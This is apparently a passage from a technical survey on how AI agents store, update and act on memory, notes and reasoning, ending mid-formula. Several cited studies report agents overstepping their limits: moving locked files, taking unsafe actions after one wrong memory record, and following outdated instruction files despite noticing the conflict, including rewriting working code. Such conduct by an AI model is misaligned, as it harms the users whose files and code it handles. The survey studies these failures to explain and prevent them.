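A cache works as a log only while it keeps every entry. A serving system can save memory by evicting old entries or merging several into one. After an eviction, the remaining entries may still contain traces of the missing tokens, but a developer can no longer inspect those tokens' own keys and values. Merging has the same drawback as a recurrent state, since different sets of entries can produce the same merged one. As with a memory bank, a model may also read only part of a complete cache. For example, the attention layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next select only 2,048 tokens at each step.

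Ma and colleagues' system compresses the recurrent states of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It stores each state as the common component, a compact summary and a list of the most recent writes. Every 16 tokens, it merges the recent writes into the summary, so a developer can read separate updates for at most the last few tokens.

Their system also runs most of the prompt through only 31 of the model's 48 layers, and small trained modules fill in the attention caches of the deeper layers. Across the models they tested, these caches differed from the originals by 2% to 79%, depending on the layer, though the models' predictions stayed close. With compression or shortcuts like these, a developer who recomputes the cache from the text in the ordinary way will get a different cache from the one the agent used. To replay the agent's run faithfully, the developer has to reproduce the serving system's settings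 or start from a saved copy of the cache.

### Do models keep a running answer?

A transformer could work out the current state after each update and store the result in its newest cache entries, or it could leave the updates where they are and combine them only when a question requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens, using short texts about seven boxes. Each text describes the boxes' contents, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

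Tang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal vectors. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token could tell whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). The vectors there did contain information about which objects the text had mentioned, but it was not organised by box. The model seems to gather the relevant updates in parallel once it reaches the question. The researchers found no sign that it applied them one after another in successive layers.

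*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model can retrieve such information. In the test stories, Bob might fill one container with beer while Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. Llama-3-70B marks each character, container and drink by its order in the story. To answer, it uses the marks for the character and container to find the position of the right drink, then looks back to that position to get the word.

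The evidence comes from copying internal vectors from one run into another. In one example, the correct answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the correct answer to another story is "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the last token's vector from the "tea" run into the "coffee" run at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both questions. Copying the vector after layer 56 produced "tea". The vector therefore held a pointer to a position in the middle layers and the word at that position in the later ones.

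Prakash and colleagues found a similar process when a story adds that one character can see what the other does. Changing that sentence's vectors in layers 10 to 23 affected the answer, as did changing the vectors of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to change both to affect the answer. This suggests that the model looks up the sentence when it processes the question, so a later fact can change a character's apparent belief without changing any earlier cache entry.

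Models can learn other methods when they train on a narrower task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to report the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. The models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then fours, then eights, as the computation moved up the layers. Some first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, which ruled out half the possible orders. The researchers found no evidence that the models simulated the rearrangements one at a time. The intermediate results mostly described how a stretch of the sequence would rearrange the objects, rather than the order of the objects at that point.

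A recurrent layer must carry a running result because it cannot reread earlier tokens, but its update rule limits what that result can be. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes earlier proofs about parity, the problem of tracking whether a switch is on or off after any number of flips. A linear recurrent network with limited numerical precision cannot solve parity if its updates can only keep or shrink parts of the state, because a flip needs a negative factor. The delta rule has this limit when β stays between 0 and 1, but products of less restricted delta-rule updates can in principle track any system with a finite number of states.

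An agent may also need to remember something that never appeared in the text. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a model that must think of a number and answer "higher" or "lower" to each guess. If no internal state preserves the number, the model cannot recover it from the conversation, and its answers may contradict each other.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

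A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's vectors, but the model may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore also used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal vectors with those from another run. If the output changes, it depends on the vectors that were replaced.

Tang and colleagues found a clear case where the two kinds of test gave different results. After an instruction to remove an object, probes could detect the removal in the vectors for both the object's name and the box's number. Erasing this information at the box number had no effect on the answer, but erasing it at the object's name, in the early layers, made the model list the removed object again. The model was therefore relying on a mark that meant roughly "this object is gone", regardless of which box it had been in.

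This works as long as each object appears only once, which was true of the original test. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 examples of each. One situation is an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 when the only hat is in Box 3. The last column shows how often erasing the mark restored the missing object in CodeLlama-13B.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object | Object restored in CodeLlama-13B |
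|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that does not contain the object | 84% | 49% | 66% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% |
| Object removed, then put in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% |

The repair worked least well when the object returned, probably because the model also had to put the removal and the later addition in the right order. These models are much older than those in current agents, and they had to answer without written reasoning. The larger model made fewer mistakes in every situation, so the error rates may not carry over to newer systems.

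A correct list of the boxes' current contents may not explain a transformer's answer. In these failures, an instruction about Box 0 changed the model's answer about Box 3 without changing Box 3's contents. To find the cause, a developer has to examine the earlier update that the model was still using, even if a probe can decode the right answer from the model's vectors.

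## How much of a memory's value comes from its latest rewrite?

When an agent replaces its whole memory with a new version, it usually carries over much of the old one, so the new memory may be useful mainly because of something the agent wrote long before. *Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) uses the term "inherited utility" for the part of a memory's usefulness that was there before its latest rewrite. The paper's training method, Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO), subtracts this part so that a rewrite gets credit only for what it added.

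### The gain from one rewrite

MGPO uses two language models. The writer goes through a long document one passage at a time and, after each passage, replaces its memory with a new text of at most 256 tokens. The reader receives a passage together with a memory and extracts facts. Training changes only the writer, so if the reader scores differently on the same passage with two different memories, the difference comes from the memories, apart from random variation in the reader's output.

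Let F(t, j) be the reader's expected score on target j, the facts it should extract at passage j, when it has the memory from rewrite t. F(0, j) is its score with an empty memory. In a document with N passages, the memory gain of rewrite t is

MGₜ = the sum, over j from t to N, of [F(t, j) − F(t−1, j)]

The formula compares the memories just before and just after the rewrite on the current target and every later one. Suppose a document has two passages and the reader scores as follows:

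| Memory given to the reader | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After rewrite 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After rewrite 2 | | 0.65 |

The gains are

MG₁ = (0.50 − 0.20) + (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.70

MG₂ = 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05

The second memory scores higher than the first, whether we test both on target 2 or test each on its own passage. But the reader would have scored 0.60 on target 2 without the second rewrite, so that rewrite raised the score by only 0.05.

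Tang, Liu and Sarabi describe a similar case from a computer-vision paper. After the first passage, the writer recorded that the paper tested a method called OHEM on the PASCAL VOC 2007 image collection. It left the memory unchanged for the next three passages. The fourth passage mentions OHEM but not the image collection, and the reader used the memory to connect the two. Without the memory, the reader instead produced two wrong pairs involving Caffe, the software the researchers used to program the method. The memory after the fourth passage is clearly useful, but its value comes from what the writer recorded after the first passage, because the latest rewrite added nothing.

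### Why subtracting inherited utility doesn't change the goal

For each target, the gains add up to the reader's final score minus its score with an empty memory, because the intermediate scores cancel. In the example, all the gains add up to 0.75, which is the total score along the actual run (0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15) minus the 0.40 that the reader would have scored with no memory.

The inherited utility at step t is the total that the old memory would score on all the remaining targets:

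Φₜ = the sum, over j from t to N, of F(t−1, j)

Each gain can then be written as the score on the current target plus a difference between two inherited utilities:

MGₜ = F(t, t) + Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ

In the example, Φ₁ = 0.40, Φ₂ = 0.60 and Φ₃ = 0, which gives 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.70 and 0.65 + 0 − 0.60 = 0.05, as before.

A rewrite also affects later rewrites, because the writer starts each one from the memory it left. MGPO therefore trains each rewrite on its return, Gₜ, which is its own gain plus all the later ones. When we add these up, every inherited utility cancels except the first:

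Gₜ = [F(t, t) + … + F(N, N)] − Φₜ

The returns in the example are 0.75 and 0.05.

The writer learns by policy gradient, a method that changes the model's weights to make a rewrite more likely in proportion to its return. Each update is the return multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of the rewrite's probability. Since Φₜ depends only on the old memory and the remaining targets, it is the same whichever rewrite m the writer goes on to produce. Its average effect on the update is zero, because

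the sum, over all m, of P(m) × ∇log P(m) = ∇(the sum of all P(m)) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose that at the second step the writer is equally likely to produce a rewrite that scores 0.65 or one that scores 0.55, and that the trainable weight is the log-odds of the better rewrite. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the better rewrite and −0.5 for the worse one. With the raw scores, the update is either +0.325 or −0.275, which averages +0.025. If we first subtract the inherited score of 0.60, the returns are +0.05 and −0.05, and the update is +0.025 in both cases, so the average is the same but the variance is zero.

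The general result comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. It proved that a developer can add a reward equal to the change in any function of the state without changing the best way to act. Apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the best way to act unless the developer assumes more about the task. MGPO's updates also involve running averages, rescaling and clipping, so the equality applies to the underlying objective but not exactly to each update.

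### Results on scientific papers

Tang, Liu and Sarabi trained a writer based on Qwen3-8B on SciREX, an annotated collection of scientific papers, with Qwen3-14B as the reader. The reader had to find the methods, tasks, datasets and metrics in each paper's reported results, and pair up those that belonged to the same result. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on 66 test papers. It includes MemAgent, an earlier method that trains the writer on the final outcome alone.

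| Writer | Average memory (tokens) | Items (F1) | Pairs (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Before MGPO training | 202 | 37.8 | 15.5 |
| MemAgent | 64 | 50.9 | 24.9 |
| MGPO | 43 | 51.3 | 26.5 |

Before training, the writer's notes made the reader slightly worse than having no notes. Training made the notes much shorter and more useful, but the lead over MemAgent is small. In another version, the researchers kept the same memory gains but compared each return with other attempts' returns on the same document instead of with a running average. That version scored only 45.5 and 20.1, so the results depend on more than the rule for assigning credit.

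A more direct test compared four such rules. The last two columns show the return each rule would assign to the rewrites in the two-passage example.

| Rule | Return for a rewrite | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERMINAL | Final score for the whole document | Same for both | Same for both |
| FACTUAL | Scores on the current and later passages | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| MYOPIC | Each rewrite's improvement on its own passage, from this one onwards | 0.35 | 0.05 |
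| FULL | Memory gains from this rewrite onwards | 0.75 | 0.05 |

FULL (MGPO) was the only rule that consistently did better than no memory on both items and pairs. It also gave clearly higher precision when the evidence for a fact was many passages apart.

The example suggests why MYOPIC did badly. Suppose the first memory had been useless for target 2, scoring 0.20 instead of 0.60, while the second still scored 0.65. The first rewrite's return under MYOPIC would rise from 0.35 to 0.75, because the second rewrite would make a bigger improvement. The rule therefore favours a writer that delays saving information until just before the reader needs it.

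FULL and FACTUAL have the same average gradient, so FULL's advantage has to come from how training behaves with a limited number of samples. To measure the noise, Tang, Liu and Sarabi sampled up to four alternative rewrites at each of 261 points in the test papers and compared their gradients. The variance was 24.9% lower with MGPO than with FACTUAL (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 42.6%). This supports their explanation, but they measured it on an untrained writer and for only 12,288 of its roughly eight billion weights. The error bars in the comparison of the four rules come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

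### Scoring an answer before and after a write

*HiMPO* (Yan, Shen et al., 2026) uses a similar comparison for agents that search for information and keep a compressed memory of what they find. The paper points out that the final answer can be wrong even when the agent wrote a good note, because the agent may have faithfully recorded false search results. The note is bad if the search results were correct and the agent left out the key fact. A reward based on the final answer treats both cases alike.

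An earlier method, MemPO, scores a memory by how likely it makes the correct answer, which includes everything the memory inherited. HiMPO scores the write:

Δₜ = S(new memory) − S(old memory)

S is the correct answer's average log-likelihood per token. The question and the latest search result stay in the model's context both times, so a write that only repeats a misleading result scores close to zero.

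By the same reasoning, a write that faithfully saves a correct result may score close to zero at first. Its value appears once the search result has left the context. MGPO can measure this value by testing the memory on later targets, while HiMPO passes some of the credit for later writes back to earlier ones.

HiMPO also compares each Δₜ with those from other attempts at the same question, and gives the result more weight when it agrees with a second measure, the model's likelihood of producing that write given the correct answer. It removes negative memory credit when the agent's final answer was correct. A model with seven billion weights averaged 43.1% exactly correct answers across three tests without memory credit, 47.3% with the before-and-after comparison alone, and 49.8% with all the adjustments as well. The adjustments improved training but make the final credit harder to interpret,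 because a write that made the correct answer more likely can still receive negative credit if other attempts did better. The raw Δₜ is therefore more useful for explaining a decision.

### Credit for recovered facts

In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Tencent to write memories for several existing memory systems. Their training data divide conversations into chunks of about ten turns and list the facts each chunk introduced. A frozen model answers questions using the finished memory, and a frozen judge checks which listed facts the answer contains. Each recovered fact earns credit for the chunk it came from, without any comparison of memories before and after a write. Training also rewards the memory-writing model for answers to short questions about individual chunks and penalises it for letting the memory grow too much.

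Suppose a customer mentions an allergy on Monday and again on Thursday, but the agent saves it only on Thursday. If the training data list Monday's chunk as the source, Monday's memory update gets credit for a later answer that mentions the allergy, even though that update didn't save it. Fei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their attribution "evidence-based rather than counterfactual".

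Their writer averaged 55.49% on benchmarks across four memory systems, compared with 54.62% for Claude Opus 5 and 47.66% for the base model. They did not test the writer without the attribution, so it is unclear how much the attribution contributed.

They also compare eight attempts at writing each chunk. After the first chunk in a group, each attempt continues from its own earlier memory, so one attempt can do better than another because of what it inherited. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the writer process the next session several times from the same saved memory.

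A rewrite can also be compared with the other rewrites the writer might have produced, instead of with the previous memory. If it preserves an allergy warning that most attempts would have dropped, it gains nothing over the old memory but does better than most of the alternatives. A manager needs the comparison with the old memory to see what the agent added, and the comparison with the alternatives to judge whether it handled the session well.

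### From training to explanation

The before-and-after comparison is easy to adapt to explaining past behaviour. For a single target, it is the telescoping method with the reader's score as the measure. *MemPilot* (2026) applies the comparison to the stages in which an agent gathers evidence. It prompts the model for a short answer after each stage and credits the stage with the change in answer quality.

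An investigator could use later targets, as MGPO does, to find an old note that became important weeks afterwards. MGPO's training requires those targets and their correct answers in advance. An investigator reviewing a finished run has the later situations in the log, but often not the correct responses. The investigator could instead measure the probability of the action the agent took, as in the refund example.

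A harder problem with using logged situations is that an agent's memory affects what it does and therefore what happens to it next, whereas the passages of a document arrive in the same order whatever the writer remembers. If the courier's agent had not saved the weather report, it might have left a parcel on a wet porch and received a complaint, but the log contains no such situation. MGPO also compares the new memory with an old one that stays frozen for all the remaining targets, but without the rewrite, the agent might have saved the same fact an hour later. A memory gain therefore measures a rewrite's value relative to the memory it replaced, which can differ from its value relative to what would have happened without the rewrite.

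Tang, Liu and Sarabi also acknowledge that when several rewrites complement each other, the last one gets the credit for their joint effect, as with the two notes in the refund example.

The scores also depend on the reader. The same trained writer raised the F1 score for items by 11.3 points with Qwen3-14B as the reader but by only 2.7 with Mistral Nemo. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found a related difficulty when they scored steps in mathematical reasoning by how much each step raised another model's chance of solving the problem. A very strong model can succeed with or without a good step, and a very weak one fails either way, so neither model's results separate good steps from bad. A developer training a writer can choose a reader that shows clear differences, but when explaining a decision, the reader has to be the model that made it.

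Even for a single model, a memory's value varies with the situation, as Behnam and Wang's experiments showed. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent from the same point with and without one memory in its prompt. In 1,041 tests on simulated household tasks, 86.9% of the memories made no measurable difference to the agent's behaviour. The average benefit was 0.176 in situations involving a failure and 0.029 elsewhere. The measured benefit also depends on how far ahead the test extends.

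As with RUDDER, better training results are weak evidence that the individual credits are right. Subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the new rewrite leaves the average gradient unchanged. If that number also reduces noise, it could improve training even if it doesn't measure what the old memory contributed.

Testing an explanation requires changing the memory and observing the agent. Yan, Shen and colleagues did this with HiMPO in 250 runs. In each run, they chose the highest-credit write, the lowest-credit write and a random one. They replaced each chosen memory with its previous version and let the agent continue with real searches. The F1 score of the final answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.030 for the highest-credit writes, 0.011 for the random ones and 0.003 for the lowest-credit ones. Only the fall for the highest-credit writes was clearly different from zero, with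 a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.057.

The correlation between a write's credit and its effect was 0.16, compared with −0.08 for MemPO's scores. Yan, Shen and colleagues used the adjusted credits here, so the correlation for the raw differences might be higher or lower. With a correlation this low, the credits can help in choosing which writes to replay first, but they are a poor measure of how much any particular write mattered.

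## Do agents act on their notes or on what has happened since?

A note can be correct when an agent writes it and wrong by the time the agent next acts. Suppose the courier's agent notes at noon that a customer's garage is open, and a message at two reports that someone has pressed the garage door button. The agent has to combine the note and the message to know that the garage is now closed. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents on changes of this kind and found that whether they took account of a change depended mainly on whether they reasoned just before acting.

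### The file-lock task

The agent manages three log files and a report. Each file is in a working folder or an archive, and is locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log without touching a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns.

The opening message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job picks a random file and locks it if it was unlocked, or unlocks it if it was locked. The job announces which file it changed but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can check whether a file is locked, but this uses a turn. All observations and commands stay in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current locks from the history. A simple program that replays the events gets every lock right.

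Mouseli and Moayedi used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both can reason in writing before giving a command or give it directly, so the researchers could turn reasoning off without changing the model. They separately varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt. The agent's short replies often included a line such as "beta.log is unlocked", so these replies served as notes.

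The table shows the violation rate, the percentage of attempted file moves and deletions that targeted a locked file.

| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text kept in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Yes | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

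For Qwen3-8B, reasoning before each command lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, even when the program deleted that reasoning before the next turn. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only another 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two effects were 10.4 and about 1.4 points. Reasoning also raised Qwen3-8B's rate of completing the whole task from 44% to 76%, so the agents did not avoid violations by doing less.

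Retained reasoning helped more in longer episodes, lowering Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 2.8 points in episodes with sixteen turns and seven switches. It also helped agents that did not reason before the current command. At 400 saved decision points, keeping all the earlier text reduced violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. But some of this reduction came from caution. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files when it relied on old reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh and had only its old commands.

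### When a correct note goes out of date

To see why old reasoning cannot replace new reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi looked for points in saved runs where the agent's latest note about a log file was correct and nothing had since affected that file's lock. At each point, they made two versions of the prompt, identical except that one included a notice that the file's lock had been switched, which made the note wrong. The agent then chose its next command in both versions.

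For each model, the switch locked the file in 75 cases, which should have made the agent less likely to move it, and unlocked the file in another 75. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file when its notes stayed in the prompt.

| Reasoning before the command | Effect of the switch | Moves without the switch | Moves after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Locks the file | 36 | 31 |
| No | Unlocks the file | 3 | 9 |
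| Yes | Locks the file | 52 | 21 |
| Yes | Unlocks the file | 0 | 19 |

The researchers measure update sensitivity, which is the net number of changes in the right direction divided by the number of cases. It is (5 + 6)/150 = 0.07 without reasoning and (31 + 19)/150 = 0.33 with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding values are 0.11 and 0.31. To score 1, an agent would have to move the file every time it was unlocked and never when it was locked. A good agent would score below 1, because it may have something else to do first.

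An outdated note can be worse than no note. After a switch locked the file, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved it in 31 of 75 cases when its notes were in the prompt, but in only 10 when they were not. Outdated notes did not increase unsafe moves by Qwen3.5-9B, which made 17 with its notes and 20 without them. Correct notes helped both models. In cases where the file stayed locked, notes reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3 for Qwen3-8B and from 10 to 0 for Qwen3.5-9B.

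Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 cases. In all of them, the background job had already switched that file's lock earlier in the episode, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In 11 cases, it made this mistake even though it wrote that the file had been switched "again". Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each announcement with its position in the history and told the model that each was a separate event. In a new comparison, this reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The labels did not reveal any lock's value, so the model seems to have had trouble telling repeated events apart.

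### Accurate information that doesn't lead to a safe action

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether reasoning helps because it works out the current locks. On 400 saved prompts, they found that giving the agent this information directly helped less than letting it reason. The model's own reasoning lowered the violation rate from 49% to 6% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 4% for Qwen3.5-9B. An accurate table of every file's lock and location, placed just before the command, lowered it only to 32% and 16%. The table also made both models attempt more moves, so the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 for Qwen3-8B and hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B. The models often moved files that the table listed as locked.

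The content of the reasoning did matter. Putting the same number of dots in its place had little effect on the violation rate, and reasoning taken from another episode did not lower it. Another test used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, and had the model reason about each. With the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning it wrote for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs when its reasoning was swapped in the same way.

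Changing only the explicit statements about the lock in the reasoning altered the decision to move the file in just one pair. The models therefore seem to follow the conclusions and the plan in their reasoning more than the facts it lists. When the models had to work out the lock's state from an announced switch, swapping the reasoning also redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

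### What the model answers and what it does

A developer might try to find out what a non-reasoning agent is acting on by asking it whether a file is locked. Mouseli and Moayedi asked models this question and compared the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked". They scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last written value was still current, but 0.28 when later switches had made that value wrong, so it tended to answer with the old value. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.85 and 0.56, respectively.

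But outdated beliefs explain few of Qwen3-8B's violations. When it acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files whose last written value was "locked" and had not changed since. Its answers about such files are almost always right, so it could report that a file was locked and still try to move it.

The researchers then used activation patching to see which parts of the prompt the answer and the action depended on. They followed the same history with either the question or the marker that calls for a command, and copied internal vectors from a run with a locked file to a run with an unlocked one. In one middle layer of Qwen3-8B, copying the vectors for the history, except for the token that stated the lock, reproduced 57% of the difference in the action's log-probability. For the answer, copying the vectors for the same part of the history reproduced at most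 19% in the middle layers, while copying those for the words of the question reproduced up to 72%. The results for Qwen3.5-9B were similar. The question is much longer than the command marker, which may account for some of the contrast.

Reading the model's internal vectors was no more reliable a guide to what the model used. One probe told locked from unlocked files with a score of 0.98 to 0.99, but changing the vectors along the direction the probe had learned reproduced at most 2% of the difference in the model's answer.

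### Problems for both kinds of explanation

A state-based explanation can list the right contents and still fail to account for the action. For example, someone who saw the accurate table in Qwen3-8B's prompt would expect the model to leave locked files alone. If a note is outdated, leave-one-out may correctly show that it led to the move, but it can't show that the note was wrong, because that depends on an event after the note was written.

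An update-based explanation would include that event but could easily make it look unimportant. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file almost as often after a switch had locked it as before, so telescoping would give the announcement a share close to zero. That share would be correct, since the announcement had little effect on what the agent did, but it should have had a large effect. To find such mistakes, an investigator has to compare each update's actual share with the share it would have if the agent had responded correctly.

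Both kinds of explanation can miss the reasoning a model writes as it chooses an action. If the program deletes this reasoning after each turn, it is neither in the state the agent had at the start of the turn nor in the updates that produced that state. A complete state still determines the probability of each action, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. To explain a particular action, a developer also needs the reasoning from that run and a way to test its effect.

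### Does earlier reasoning matter more in other tasks?

These results come from two small models made by the same developer, tested on one simple task of at most sixteen turns. In the outdated-note test, the researchers added most of the announcements to saved runs. The agent could always reread the full list of events, so notes probably matter more to an agent that summarises or clears its history.

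Other studies suggest that the small benefit of keeping earlier reasoning does not hold for every model. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested eight models on tool-using tasks with two to eight turns, deleting the reasoning from earlier turns but keeping the actions, the results and the current turn's reasoning. Deletion lowered task success by as much as 51.3 percentage points and raised it by at most 3.9, and the effect varied almost as widely among models with about 32 billion weights. On tasks from the same benchmark, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's results by about 3–5%.

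The effect of keeping reasoning also depends on the type of task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports especially large benefits in web research and software engineering. But in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash had lower average results on three of four conversational tasks when it kept its reasoning.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long a piece of reasoning remains useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B in a simulated science laboratory and an online shop, removed all the reasoning after a chosen turn, and checked whether the model still produced the same later actions. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some supported several. They argue that an agent needs to reason again only when a change in its situation makes the earlier reasoning insufficient.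 In the file-lock task, such a change came every two turns.

### Outdated notes in larger agents

The gap between answering and acting also appears in larger models. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact out of date without directly contradicting it. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. *STALE* tests models with a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a request that wrongly assumes it does, and an ordinary request that depends on the current fact. The table shows how often models responded correctly when both remarks concerned the same fact.

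| Model | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 1% | 21.5% |

The gap persisted when a memory system retrieved the new information. LightMem, running on the older model GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the later remark for 67.8% of the ordinary requests but failed in 78.6% of those cases.

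A single wrong record can make a capable agent act unsafely and fail at its tasks. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, gave a coding agent based on GPT-5.6-sol 150 tasks and stored records of facts such as whether a branch of the code was protected from forced changes. Making one record wrong lowered the share of tasks the agent handled correctly and safely from 80.7% to 38.7%, and raised the share with an unsafe action from zero to 42.7%. Deleting the record instead of making it wrong led to unsafe actions in only 9.3% of tasks, but the agent still handled only 45.3% correctly because it lacked information it needed. On a separate set of tasks with wrong records, the researchers told the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh what it knew. It did so in 105 of 150 cases, but handled only 42.0% of the 150 correctly.

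Correcting a wrong fact in an agent's memory may not be enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly when their memory held the corrected fact but also an outdated conclusion, and 99.6% when the conclusion was removed.

Some agents notice the conflict and follow the outdated text anyway. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file 86.2% of the time in those runs. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20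 of its 80 runs.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that agents receive the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and that developers train models to give instructions priority. Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the file raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Here the agents had the right information and had noticed the change, but gave it less authority than the old text. An explanation of their choices must therefore include how they rank their sources, as well as what those sources contain and when they changed.

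Outdated text does less harm when the agent encounters the current facts while it works. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) studied three real instructions that became wrong when developers moved files. Agents ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but never used an outdated code location, because their tasks did not require it. They fixed the bug in nearly every run and usually worked around the wrong path within a few calls. However, in 19 of 40 runs with the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its fix ran no tests. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same error.

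An agent's written response may not reveal that it depends on an old fact. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had models check draft responses for outdated assumptions. In open-ended responses, even GPT-5.5 found only 38% of these assumptions, because the drafts rarely stated them. Sun and He's system instead begins by listing what has changed about the user. It confirms that the evidence for each change is newer than the evidence for the old fact, then checks the draft against the new value. This raised the overall score on the STALE scenarios from 68.6% to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the confirmed changes, reached only 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the confirmed changes. The method gave no improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

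## What happens when one sentence of a scratchpad is changed?

A model writes its reasoning one sentence at a time, so each sentence is an update to its scratchpad. In the file-lock task, replacing a whole piece of reasoning often changed the agent's command. Finding the sentence responsible is harder, because changing one sentence also changes what the model writes after it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to measure a single sentence's effect.

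### Three tests

In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first binary digit is a zero that doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model at first works towards 20. In its thirteenth sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually leads it to 19.

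The simplest test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each point and compared the answers from just before and just after each sentence. This test misses the thirteenth sentence, probably because by then the model has chosen a calculation but not yet done it.

In resampling, the model instead writes the rest of its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. The thirteenth sentence now stands out, because the share of correct answers rises sharply once it is included.

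Both tests fit the telescoping method if f is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, either when it has to stop now or when it continues reasoning. Resampling also counts a sentence's influence on later sentences.

When the model resamples, however, it may write much the same sentence again. The third test therefore counts only the runs in which the replacement has a different meaning. A small language model converts both sentences to vectors, and the researchers treat them as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, roughly the median in their data. If Sᵢ is the original sentence and Tᵢ its replacement, then

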